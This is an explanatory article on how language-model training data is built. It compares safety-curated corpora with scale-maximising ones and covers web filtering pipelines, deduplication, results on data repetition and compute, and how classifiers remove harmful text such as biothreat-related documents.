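# Safety-Curated and Scale-Maximising Training Data for Language Models

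## Two ways of sourcing training text

A language model is a program that learns to write from a large body of existing text, and its developers decide what that text contains. Some developers build a scale-maximising corpus by gathering as much text as they can, usually from crawls of the web, and filtering it only as far as filtering makes the model more capable. Others build a safety-curated corpus by removing or rewriting harmful material, or adding examples of good conduct, to change what the model knows or how it behaves. The dispute between the two approaches is mostly about how much ability the model loses through curation and how much control over it the developer gains.

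### From raw text to an assistant

A model reads text as tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced the model GPT-2, wrote the task as a product of conditional probabilities. For a passage x made up of the tokens s₁ to sₙ,

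p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the model's probability for one token, given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns high probability to the passages in the corpus. Nobody labels the text or trains the model on any other task.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers, preference data (judgements about which of two answers is better) or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for those that score well. Developers can work on safety at either stage. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal information from the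 pretraining text. They then trained one copy of the pretrained model on principles of conduct, using example answers and reinforcement learning, and merged what it had learned with the abilities of another copy trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

Pretraining text matters because a model can learn only from the data it gets, as Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's In My Big Data?*. The model picks up knowledge from this text. Radford and colleagues found stray sentences in GPT-2's training text that quote a French phrase and then translate it into English, and a model that gets better at predicting such sentences learns a little translation. The model also picks up a manner of writing. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, cite tests in which models like GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, wrote highly toxic sentences even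 after harmless prompts.

Post-training can change such habits, but it starts from what the model learned in pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes pretraining as the key stage in which models develop their core representations of knowledge. Later training may do little more than cover these over. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of text) typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model and can be revived by more fine-tuning.

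### The range between the two

Hardly any corpus is at either extreme. Most large corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and much of the web is poor training material. Elazar and colleagues searched ten widely used corpora, most of them drawn at least partly from the web, and found large amounts of duplicate text, toxic language and personal details. About half the documents in RedPajama, a corpus built to reproduce the training data of Meta's Llama model, were duplicates.

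Developers who want scale also filter their data. Radford and colleagues wanted "as large and diverse a dataset as possible", but they avoided Common Crawl because of its quality problems. They kept only pages linked in posts on the forum Reddit with at least 3 karma, Reddit's tally of votes, which left slightly more than 8 million documents. C4, another corpus of web text, excludes every page that contains any of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex. Later pipelines discard most of Common Crawl. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) note in *DataComp-LM*, a testbed for comparing training sets, that most of this work aims to improve model performance.

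The safety-curated pretraining corpora studied so far start from the same web text as scale-maximising corpora. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on a deduplicated version of the DataComp-LM data, and their stricter filter removed only 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Other methods need not delete anything. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) inserts synthetic text, written to order by a model, into an existing training mix. Maini and colleagues rewrite harmful text in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). One of their templates instructs a model to recast it as a conversation in which a parent explains to a middle-school child why an idea is sensitive, and every line has to be safe out of context.

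### What curation is for

Developers curate training text for quality, legal permission and safety. A quality filter keeps text they expect to make a model more capable. A permission filter keeps text they have a right to use, for instance because its licence allows it. A safety filter removes text they judge harmful or dangerous, however well written it is.

The three purposes can call for different decisions about the same document. The longest document that Elazar and colleagues found in RedPajama is an encyclopedia of the social sciences, about 28 million tokens long. The text is good and hardly dangerous, but neither a quality filter nor a safety filter can determine whether a developer may copy it. A careful paper on how a flu virus came to spread between mammals might pass a quality filter and carry an open licence, yet be exactly the kind of text that a filter for weapons biology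 is meant to remove. Sometimes one step serves two purposes. Li and colleagues remove duplicates because models then perform better, while the developers of Beam list the same step under safety, as a guard against memorisation. But a filter that raises exam scores may leave dangerous text in the data, so evidence about quality filters cannot replace evidence about safety filters.

Safety curation can be divided further by aim. A developer may want to remove knowledge, so that the model cannot explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, or to shape conduct, so that the model does not abuse people or comply with requests it should refuse. The results so far differ for the two aims. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, their models lacked the knowledge and were slow to regain it under further training. Maini's group and one other team instead filtered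 toxic and otherwise harmful text, and both found that, after safety post-training, their models were sometimes more vulnerable to certain adversarial prompts than models trained on unfiltered text.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small subset of documents, so a filter can remove their source. They suggest that toxicity, or a readiness to comply, can emerge without exact knowledge. Not everyone expects filtering to have the same limits. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) distinguishes filtering for dangerous capabilities from filtering for misalignment, roughly the risk that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Its experiments cover only capabilities, but it hypothesises that the results extend to misalignment. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers do not yet understand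 for which types of capability data curation is effective. Results from filtering biology text are therefore weak evidence about filtering for toxicity, and vice versa.

### How the dispute began

The case for scale goes back to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and data. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of the model on the same web text, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that performance improved steadily with size across tasks. Even the largest model had not fully fitted the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, scaled up to 175 billion parameters with GPT-3. GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no further training. Its accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA rose from 64.3% with no examples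 to 71.2% with several.

The curves in both papers, though, show the effect of model size, not the choice of text. They are good evidence that a large model can gain broad ability from a broad corpus, but they don't show whether a smaller or cleaner corpus would have done as well.

Bender and colleagues objected in 2021 that a large corpus is not necessarily diverse. Reddit's users had in effect selected GPT-2's training text, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering with word lists could further reduce diversity. C4's list excludes words such as "twink", which also suppresses writing from online spaces that LGBTQ people have built for themselves. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to decide what to put into a corpus instead of gathering everything and filtering it afterwards. They also wanted developers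 to collect only as much as they could document, arguing that undocumented data does harm for which nobody can be held accountable.

Their argument was about bias and accountability, not weapons knowledge, and they trained no models to test their proposal. Current safety filtering would probably not satisfy them either, since it mostly removes unwanted text after collection.

This has led to two testable claims. The first is that training on more text, with less filtered out, makes a model more capable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) takes this claim furthest, concluding that with enough computation "the best data filter is no data filter". The second is that curation improves controllability, meaning how reliably developers can make a model lack an ability or follow a rule of conduct. Bengio and colleagues make a version of this claim when they write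 that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. Both claims could be true, in which case developers face a trade-off between capability and control. It could also turn out that some filters improve control without measurably reducing capability, while others reduce capability and add little control.

### Why the test needs matched models

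Comparing one company's model trained on carefully filtered text with another company's model trained on nearly everything does not isolate the effect of the training data. Li and colleagues explain that the two models will also differ in architecture, amount of computation and training settings, and any of these can affect the test scores.

Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on their filtered web corpus, scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much computation in training. Those two scores are not enough to determine which training text was better. Outsiders can't inspect the text either, because the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma do not publish their training sets. Post-training also complicates comparisons of the models' behaviour. If Beam declines a request, the cause may be the pretraining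 filter, the separate safety training, or both.

Researchers therefore train a matched pair of models that differ only in their data. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports such a comparison for quality, in which Gemma 3 models were trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens of web text, either selected by the paper's filter or drawn at random. The filtered text gave significantly better results on 8 common tasks. The filter also outperformed an earlier one from the FineWeb-Edu corpus, but the paper calls this result inconclusive because the two filters relied on different language models to grade the text.

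O'Brien and colleagues applied the same logic to safety. Their filtered and unfiltered models have the same architecture, with 6.9 billion parameters, and each read 550 billion tokens. Filtering left fewer documents, so the filtered models read a small part of their text twice to reach that total. Mohri and colleagues instead started each comparison from one pool of web text. For the full pool and each filtered version, they increased model size and training length until the gains levelled off or their computing budget ran out, then compared the best results. The two designs can give different answers, because matching the number of tokens measures how much performance is lost to filtering under a given training budget, while Mohri's design measures the loss when computation is not a limit.

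Even a well-documented filter is hard to assess without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns from genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities, which can serve both medicine and harm. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

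Matched pairs are expensive because every comparison needs at least two pretraining runs, so the models tend to be small. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered model reached 50% on a test of hazard-related biology, and say that the models are not competitive with other open models of similar size. Researchers disagree about whether small pairs are a good guide to large models. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of curating data and found that results at smaller scales correlated closely with those at 7 billion parameters, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. Mohri and colleagues, however, found that the unfiltered pool went from the worst training set to the best as they added computation.

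## How a web-scale corpus is built, and when filtering costs capability

Filtering removes most of the web text that developers start with. Whether this makes a model less capable depends largely on how much computation they can use to train on the remaining text.

Three public English corpora, all drawn from Common Crawl, show the usual steps. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus of five trillion tokens, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one of 15 trillion. For the third, DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues kept 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens they had collected for DataComp-LM.

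### From crawl to plain text

Common Crawl has published snapshots of the web since 2007. The DataComp-LM pool contains everything Common Crawl gathered before 2023, about 200 billion documents. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, but crawling on this scale takes a lot of money and expertise, so builders of open corpora mostly rely on Common Crawl.

Corpus builders remove some pages before examining their text. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues filtered pages by web address, using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score based on the words in the address, mainly to exclude fraudulent and adult sites. They found that common blocklists also include popular blogging platforms, and that simple word rules easily block medical and legal pages.

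A crawled page is HTML full of menus, advertisements and cookie notices, and a program has to extract the main text. Common Crawl supplies its own extracted text, but it makes poor training data. Li and colleagues trained matched models of 1.4 billion parameters on Common Crawl's text and on text extracted by the programs resiliparse and trafilatura. They tested the models on 22 tasks and rescaled the scores so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Models trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7, compared with 24.1 for resiliparse and 24.5 for trafilatura.

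The extractor also affects what later filters keep. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran the same pages through three extractors, applied the same DCLM filters to each version, and found that different pages passed. A page can therefore fail a quality filter because the extractor handled it badly.

Next, a small classifier guesses each document's language, and builders of English corpora drop everything that doesn't score as English. In RefinedWeb, 48% of the original documents remained after this step, and language accounted for most of the loss. Mohri and colleagues found that an English filter alone kept 28.2% of the tokens in a random sample of the DataComp-LM pool. Much of what an English pipeline discards is probably ordinary text in other languages.

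### Rules, duplicates and quality scores

Simple rules then catch spam and broken pages. A repetition rule splits a document into lines, paragraphs or short word sequences and drops it if too many of them are duplicates. A stop-word rule requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the", "of" and "with", which keyword spam tends to lack. Applied alone, the repetition rule left 45.3% of the tokens in Mohri's sample, and the stop-word rule left 50.4%. A reproduction of RefinedWeb's filtering, which combines these two rules with the English filter and other similar rules, left 13%.

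The exact cut-offs matter a lot. C4's rule that every line must end in punctuation removes about 30% of tokens by itself. Penedo and colleagues left that rule out of FineWeb and searched more than 50 document statistics for cut-offs that separate better text from worse. The three rules they chose together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised average test scores by about 1%.

Filtering rules that suit ordinary prose can wrongly remove technical writing. For example, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *CuraWeb* that a rule against pages with too few alphabetic characters, meant to catch garbled text, also removes pages full of formulas. The traditional rules kept only 32.6% of their documents. When the researchers deleted five rules, relaxed three others and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules, the share kept rose to 87.3%.

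The next step removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, most pipelines use a method called MinHash, which estimates similarity cheaply. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words and computed 112 hashes (short numerical fingerprints) in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight hashes match in at least one group. If they share a fraction s of their sequences, each hash matches with probability s, so the chance of catching the pair is

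1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is about 5% for documents that are half alike, 77% for those three-quarters alike, and more than 99% for those nine-tenths alike.

More deduplication is not always better. Language filtering and basic rules left 36 trillion tokens for FineWeb. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on them was hardly better than one trained on the text before deduplication. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text they kept was worse training data than the 90% they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing very large clusters of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm.

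Finally, a quality classifier scores the remaining documents. Li and colleagues trained fastText, a small, fast text classifier, on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from a set of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were random web pages. Li and colleagues then kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. In Mohri's sample, the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline, including deduplication and this classifier, left 2.1% of the tokens.

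FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb filtered for educational value. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller classifier to predict the grades. Keeping only pages with a grade of 3 or more cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

These classifiers do not simply select text that resembles their good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal one gives a document x the score

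s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good(x) is the probability of document x among the good examples, and p_web(x) is its probability in the web pool. A document scores well when it is likely among the good examples and unlikely in the web pool, so much of the classifier's effect is to remove typical web pages.

### How much text a large model needs

Heavy filtering cut the DataComp-LM pool from 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, about 1.6% of the original. The share left in Mohri's sample was slightly higher, at 2.1%, perhaps because a small random sample contains fewer duplicates to remove.

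How far 3.8 trillion tokens go depends on the size of the model. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that, for a fixed amount of computation, developers do best to increase parameters and training tokens together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A model with one trillion parameters would then need

1 trillion × 20 = 20 trillion tokens

This is more than five times what heavy filtering leaves. The RefinedWeb rules, which keep 13% of the text, would leave about 31 trillion tokens before deduplication. Many developers also train well past 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

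A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much this helps by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of C4. They compared the models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens, repeated four times, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

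Later passes add less, because the model has already learned much of what the text can teach it. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of new tokens that a repeated corpus is worth. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first pass, then

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R* came out at about 15. While R is small, repeated text is worth almost as much as new text. By 16 passes, the repeated tokens are worth on average about 63% of new ones, and the gains flatten soon afterwards. However long training continues, D′ cannot exceed 16 times U. Applied to the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, the formula gives:

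| Passes | Tokens read | Worth in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| 4 | 15.2 trillion | 14.1 trillion |
| 6 | 22.8 trillion | 20.0 trillion |
| 16 | 60.8 trillion | 39.8 trillion |
| No limit | No limit | 60.8 trillion |

Mohri and colleagues write that 3.8 trillion tokens fall short of a trillion-parameter model's needs even with repetition. By this formula, four passes over the data would fall short, but six would be about enough. However, the formula may not hold for so large a model. The RefinedWeb paper cites a 2022 study by Hernandez and colleagues in which a hundred duplicates harmed a model with one billion parameters, while even a few could have a disproportionate effect at 175 billion. The kind of model may also matter. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same formula to compare next-token models with diffusion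 models, which learn to restore corrupted text, and concludes that diffusion models do better when data is limited.

The shortage will probably get worse. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that web text grows roughly linearly while the computation available for training grows exponentially. Developers will have increasing computation for each token, which will make it harder to justify a filter that discards 98% of the text.

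### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues examined the far end of this trend. They judged a dataset D by the lowest loss that any combination of model size and training length could reach:

L*(D) = the minimum of loss(D, M, N) over all M and N

Here M is the number of parameters and N is the number of tokens the model reads, including repeats. Computation is counted as C = 6 × M × N floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

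Training on all 240 trillion tokens was infeasible, so they trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They averaged each model's loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of texts written by a language model. All three consist of fairly clean text, and the C4 portion was in English, so the test did not obviously favour a model trained on raw web pages.

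On the 670-million-token sample, the researchers compared the full pool with the five filtered versions described above. A model with 15 million parameters always did worse when trained on the full pool than on the four looser versions, and training on up to 100 billion tokens gave no sign that this would change. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the full pool than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner. The best result came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the full pool.

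The DCLM filter may have done poorly because it kept only 2.1% of 670 million tokens, or about 14 million. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. Given a large enough model and enough training, the full pool and the looser filters still outperformed the DCLM-Baseline data.

They then enlarged the pool and compared it only with the RefinedWeb version. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token pool before unfiltered text gave better results, about three passes over a 2-billion-token pool, and ten over a 10-billion-token pool. By the formula above, that is roughly 4 × 10¹⁸, 4 × 10¹⁹ and 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a pool 15 times larger required about 150 times as much computation.

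A larger model reaches the crossing point in fewer passes. A model that is too small may never reach it, because its loss can start to rise again after about a hundred passes. The 80-million-parameter model reached the crossing point on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

From these measurements, Mohri and colleagues projected how much training compute it would take for the whole 240-trillion-token pool to beat its RefinedWeb version. They got about 10³⁰ FLOP whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from DeepSeek V4, or four passes over the pool. They estimate that the largest known pretraining runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

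The two projections give the same total of 10³⁰ FLOP but imply very different models. At 600 tokens per parameter, that compute trains a model of about 17 trillion parameters for some 40 passes over the pool. At four passes, it trains one of about 170 trillion parameters. Both projections also extrapolate to a pool 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested, and some of the crossing points behind the curves are themselves extrapolated from runs that stopped before the crossing. The 10³⁰ figure is best read as a rough sign that the crossing lies well beyond current training runs. It applies only to RefinedWeb's filtering, since Mohri and colleagues made no such projection for DCLM-Baseline.

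The "unfiltered" pool had already gone through resiliparse, which strips out menus and other clutter. Li and colleagues found that this step alone improves a model noticeably. The experiments therefore test training without language, quality and duplicate filters, but they do not cover training on raw pages.

### Why junk text does so little harm

To test whether a model can gain from web text even if most of it is poor, Mohri and colleagues added deliberately bad documents to the 670-million-token pool. One kind was random strings drawn from 10,000 made-up words of three to eight letters. The other was real web documents from outside the sample with their words shuffled.

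Adding either shuffled documents or random strings to the training data hurt the smallest model. The harm shrank as models grew, and at 330 million parameters the shuffled documents began to help. After about 11 billion training tokens, training on nearly every mixture with shuffled text gave a lower loss than training on the original pool. The exception was the mixture with eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, which Mohri and colleagues expected to overtake the pool with more training. Random strings did not consistently help, although they had little effect on large models.

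They explain the difference with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Shuffling destroys the grammar but leaves "France" and "Paris" together, so a model can still learn that the two are related. But shuffled text made models no better at predicting the first word of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the words are in order.

Mohri and colleagues also give a simplified mathematical account of why size matters. Suppose a linear model has to learn several tasks whose inputs do not overlap, and that its rank r is the number of independent patterns it can hold. Its lowest possible error is

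error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ᵨ + noise

Each σ measures the strength of one pattern, from strongest to weakest, and ρ is the number of patterns in the data. A model with r ≥ ρ can hold every pattern, so the junk doesn't harm it. A smaller model has to leave some patterns out, possibly including useful ones. A language model is far more complicated than this, so the argument makes the experimental results plausible but doesn't prove that they will hold at scale.

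False text is a different matter from junk. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model which often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital. Their second piece of theory shows when a filter would help. Let p be the share of relevant training text that gives the right answer. Let q be the rate at which the filter keeps wrong text, divided by the rate at which it keeps right text. Filtering then changes the model's probability of the right answer from p to

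p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If 90% of the text is right and the filter keeps wrong text half as often as right text, the probability rises from 90% to about 95%. If the filter is so strict that it removes a larger share of the right text than of the wrong text, q exceeds 1 and the probability falls.

The share of the web that is wrong in this way is hard to measure. In a small check, Mohri and colleagues searched for web documents related to MMLU exam questions and had a language model judge whether they supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics, the figures were 2.80 and 0.23. Most of the documents did neither. The check covered a few subjects with rare keywords, and popular misconceptions may be far more common than errors about genetics.

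### Filtering at today's budgets

Filters still bring clear gains with the computation developers have now. RefinedWeb tested successive stages of its pipeline by training models with one billion parameters on 27 billion tokens from each stage. Average accuracy on six tasks was 52.7% for English text with little other filtering, 54.3% after the filtering rules were applied and 56.2% after deduplication. With three billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, the same stages gave 57.4%, 58.2% and 59.8%. The total gain shrank from 3.5 points to 2.4. Mohri's results would predict a change in that direction, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

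Quality classifiers improve scores further. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter raised MMLU scores from 33% to 37% and scores on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. Li and colleagues found that stricter filtering also helped. Their 7-billion-parameter models scored 41.0 on the 22-task average when the classifier kept the top 10% of documents, 39.8 at 15% and 38.7 at 20%.

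These results do not contradict Mohri's, because each model had plenty of filtered text to train on. Filtering does harm mainly when the text runs out, and most such tests never reach that point. Nait Saada and colleagues deliberately avoid it by choosing cut-offs that always leave enough text for a single pass. They also note that if training were perfect, training directly on dirty text would always be the best way to prepare a model to predict dirty text. If a model trained on cleaner text predicts dirty text better, it must be because cleaner text is easier to learn from.

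The best cut-off should therefore depend on the computing budget. Mohri and colleagues credit this idea to Goyal and colleagues, who in 2024 used image-and-text models to derive a rule for setting the cut-off and concluded that with a large budget, "less aggressive filtering is best". Mohri and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues, which found that with a small budget, repeating good text can work better than training on more text of mixed quality.

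Whether a compute budget is large depends on how much text is available. In Mohri's smallest pool, unfiltered text performed better than filtered text at about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards. Muennighoff and colleagues mention that a filtered web corpus in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian may hold only about 100 million tokens. Developers working in such languages could therefore reach the point where unfiltered text performs better at a much smaller budget than those training on English. Mohri's tests do not settle this, because they measured performance mainly on English text.

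Recent work on curation has mostly looked for better filters. *FLUX* (2026) keeps a document if either of two classifiers scores it highly enough. This yields 50 billion tokens from one crawl, compared with 40 billion under the DCLM pipeline, and *FLUX* reports that the resulting models are better. However, one of the classifiers looks for text similar to benchmark questions, so it is partly built to raise benchmark scores. CuraWeb, which uses the relaxed rules described earlier, reports an average gain of 1.8% over leading corpora for three-billion-parameter models.

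In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues at Amazon (2026) divided a web corpus into 200 quality levels and searched the lower ones, which standard pipelines discard, for documents with particular strengths, such as information that does not go out of date. In text two tiers below the usual cut-off, their filter improved results by an average of 22.3% on reasoning and 19.5% on coding compared with the same tier unfiltered. On coding, the filtered text also gave better results than the top tier. Like Mohri and colleagues, they find that standard pipelines discard useful text, but they propose filtering by several criteria instead of one overall score.

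Even a good filter narrows what a model learns. Varshney and colleagues found that strict filters favour mathematics and coding, while looser ones preserve more factual knowledge. When they kept only text not tied to any particular culture, results improved on reasoning and coding but fell slightly on MMLU, which includes law and regional history. Similarly, models trained on FineWeb-Edu are better at predicting Wikipedia, academic writing and code than models trained on FineWeb, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. A developer who judges filters by exam scores alone can miss such losses.

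### Limits of the no-filter result

Mohri and colleagues rely mainly on loss, which can be a misleading guide to a filter's value because it can worsen while exam scores improve. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly selective web text. As the filter tightened, accuracy on ARC's easier questions generally rose, but loss on the reference set, the classifier's examples of good text, often got worse. With two of the reference sets, strict filtering led to a higher loss than no filtering. Mohri and colleagues also ran three simple benchmarks, which showed roughly the same trends as loss but were much noisier.

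Their training also differed from what large developers do. They used dense models, in which every parameter processes every token. They say that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, may be less stable and need more careful data selection. They did not reorder or reweight the text during training. Their small samples contained fewer duplicates than the full pool would, and text collected before 2023 includes little AI-generated writing. They also did no post-training, so the experiments do not show whether the advantage of the full pool would remain in a finished assistant.

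Mohri and colleagues also did not measure safety. They did not test whether models trained on the full pool knew more about weapons, produced more abuse or were harder to train to refuse requests. They cite work arguing that toxic text can make toxic behaviour easier to remove later, but they did not test that either, so their results apply only to capability.

The same caution applies to the filters they tested. Despite its long blocklist, RefinedWeb was about as toxic as The Pile, an older corpus that mixes web text with books and papers. Some newer pipelines filter for both quality and safety, which makes the effects of each hard to separate. CuraWeb, for instance, drops any document that scores too low on writing, coherence, completeness or safety. Together these tests cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

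A dedicated safety filter can be much narrower. Each of the filters Mohri and colleagues tested removed about half of the tokens or more, while the stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of documents. Such a filter leaves almost as much text to train on, so any loss of capability is more likely to appear in subjects close to the ones it removes than across all subjects.

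## How harmful text is found and removed

A safety filter gives each document, or each token, a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and removes anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text.

Filters can rely on crude evidence to identify harmful text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) groups most toxicity filters into lists of web addresses, lists of words, and classifiers. The builders of Dolma, an open corpus, used small fastText classifiers for hate speech and "not safe for work" material. DeepMind filtered the training text of its model Gopher with Google SafeSearch, which mainly catches pornography. Because SafeSearch is proprietary, outsiders cannot tell what else it removes.

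### Why a good classifier discards harmless text

Recall is the share of harmful documents that a filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that really are harmful. A filter that removes everything has perfect recall and terrible precision, while one that removes a single document, correctly, has perfect precision and almost no recall. Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1:

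F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 reaches 1 only when both are perfect, and it is low if either of them is low.

Precision also depends on how common harmful text is. Take an invented classifier that catches 95% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. On a test set in which half the documents are harmful, its precision is about 97% and its F1 is 0.96. Now suppose a developer runs it on a million web documents, of which one in 1,000 is harmful:

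| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents (1,000) | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless documents (999,000) | 29,970 | 969,030 |

Only 950 of the 30,920 removed documents are harmful, so precision falls to about 3% and F1 to 0.06. The classifier's error rates are unchanged, but harmless documents are so common that the 3% it wrongly flags far outnumber the harmful ones. For half of the removed documents to be harmful, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless documents.

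The filter removes only about 3% of the corpus, but the text it removes by mistake is mostly on subjects close to the target. For a weapons biology filter, that will mostly be ordinary biology and medicine, which could be a problem for a developer who wants the model to help with medical research.

A second classifier can recheck the flagged documents. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, the pair would remove about 900 harmful documents and 900 harmless ones, raising precision to 50%. The actual gain would be smaller because two classifiers are likely to misclassify many of the same documents. The second also cannot catch harmful documents that the first missed.

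### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter for biology, in which the first stage needs little compute and does most of the filtering. They aimed to remove knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless biology used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The test's makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on its topics and 66,360 on general biology.

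O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers on the target topics, then confirm in a second prompt that each term was relevant to biological risk. To drop terms common throughout biology, they kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the target papers, which left 6,178 terms. The list still includes ordinary scientific vocabulary such as "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine".

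A document stays in the corpus without a classifier checking it if it contains fewer than two listed terms. In the pretraining text, 91.58% of documents passed this way. The other 8.42% can go to the second stage, a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small model that evaluates a passage as a whole. Most of the labelled examples were scientific papers, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. They also added web pages labelled by Llama. The classifier splits long documents into chunks and flags a document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

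They set that threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they removed even documents with low scores for harmful content. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, or about one in nine of those the keyword list had flagged.

The two filters tested most closely used only the keyword list on the main pretraining text and removed every document it flagged. One of them also used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens of training, which contain more scientific and instructional text. From that text, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%.

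Building the full pipeline and running it on all the training text took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² FLOP used to train the model. About half of the filtering compute went into generating the rewritten examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the percentage may fall for larger models. This is plausible because scanning a given corpus takes the same amount of compute whatever the size of the model trained on it.

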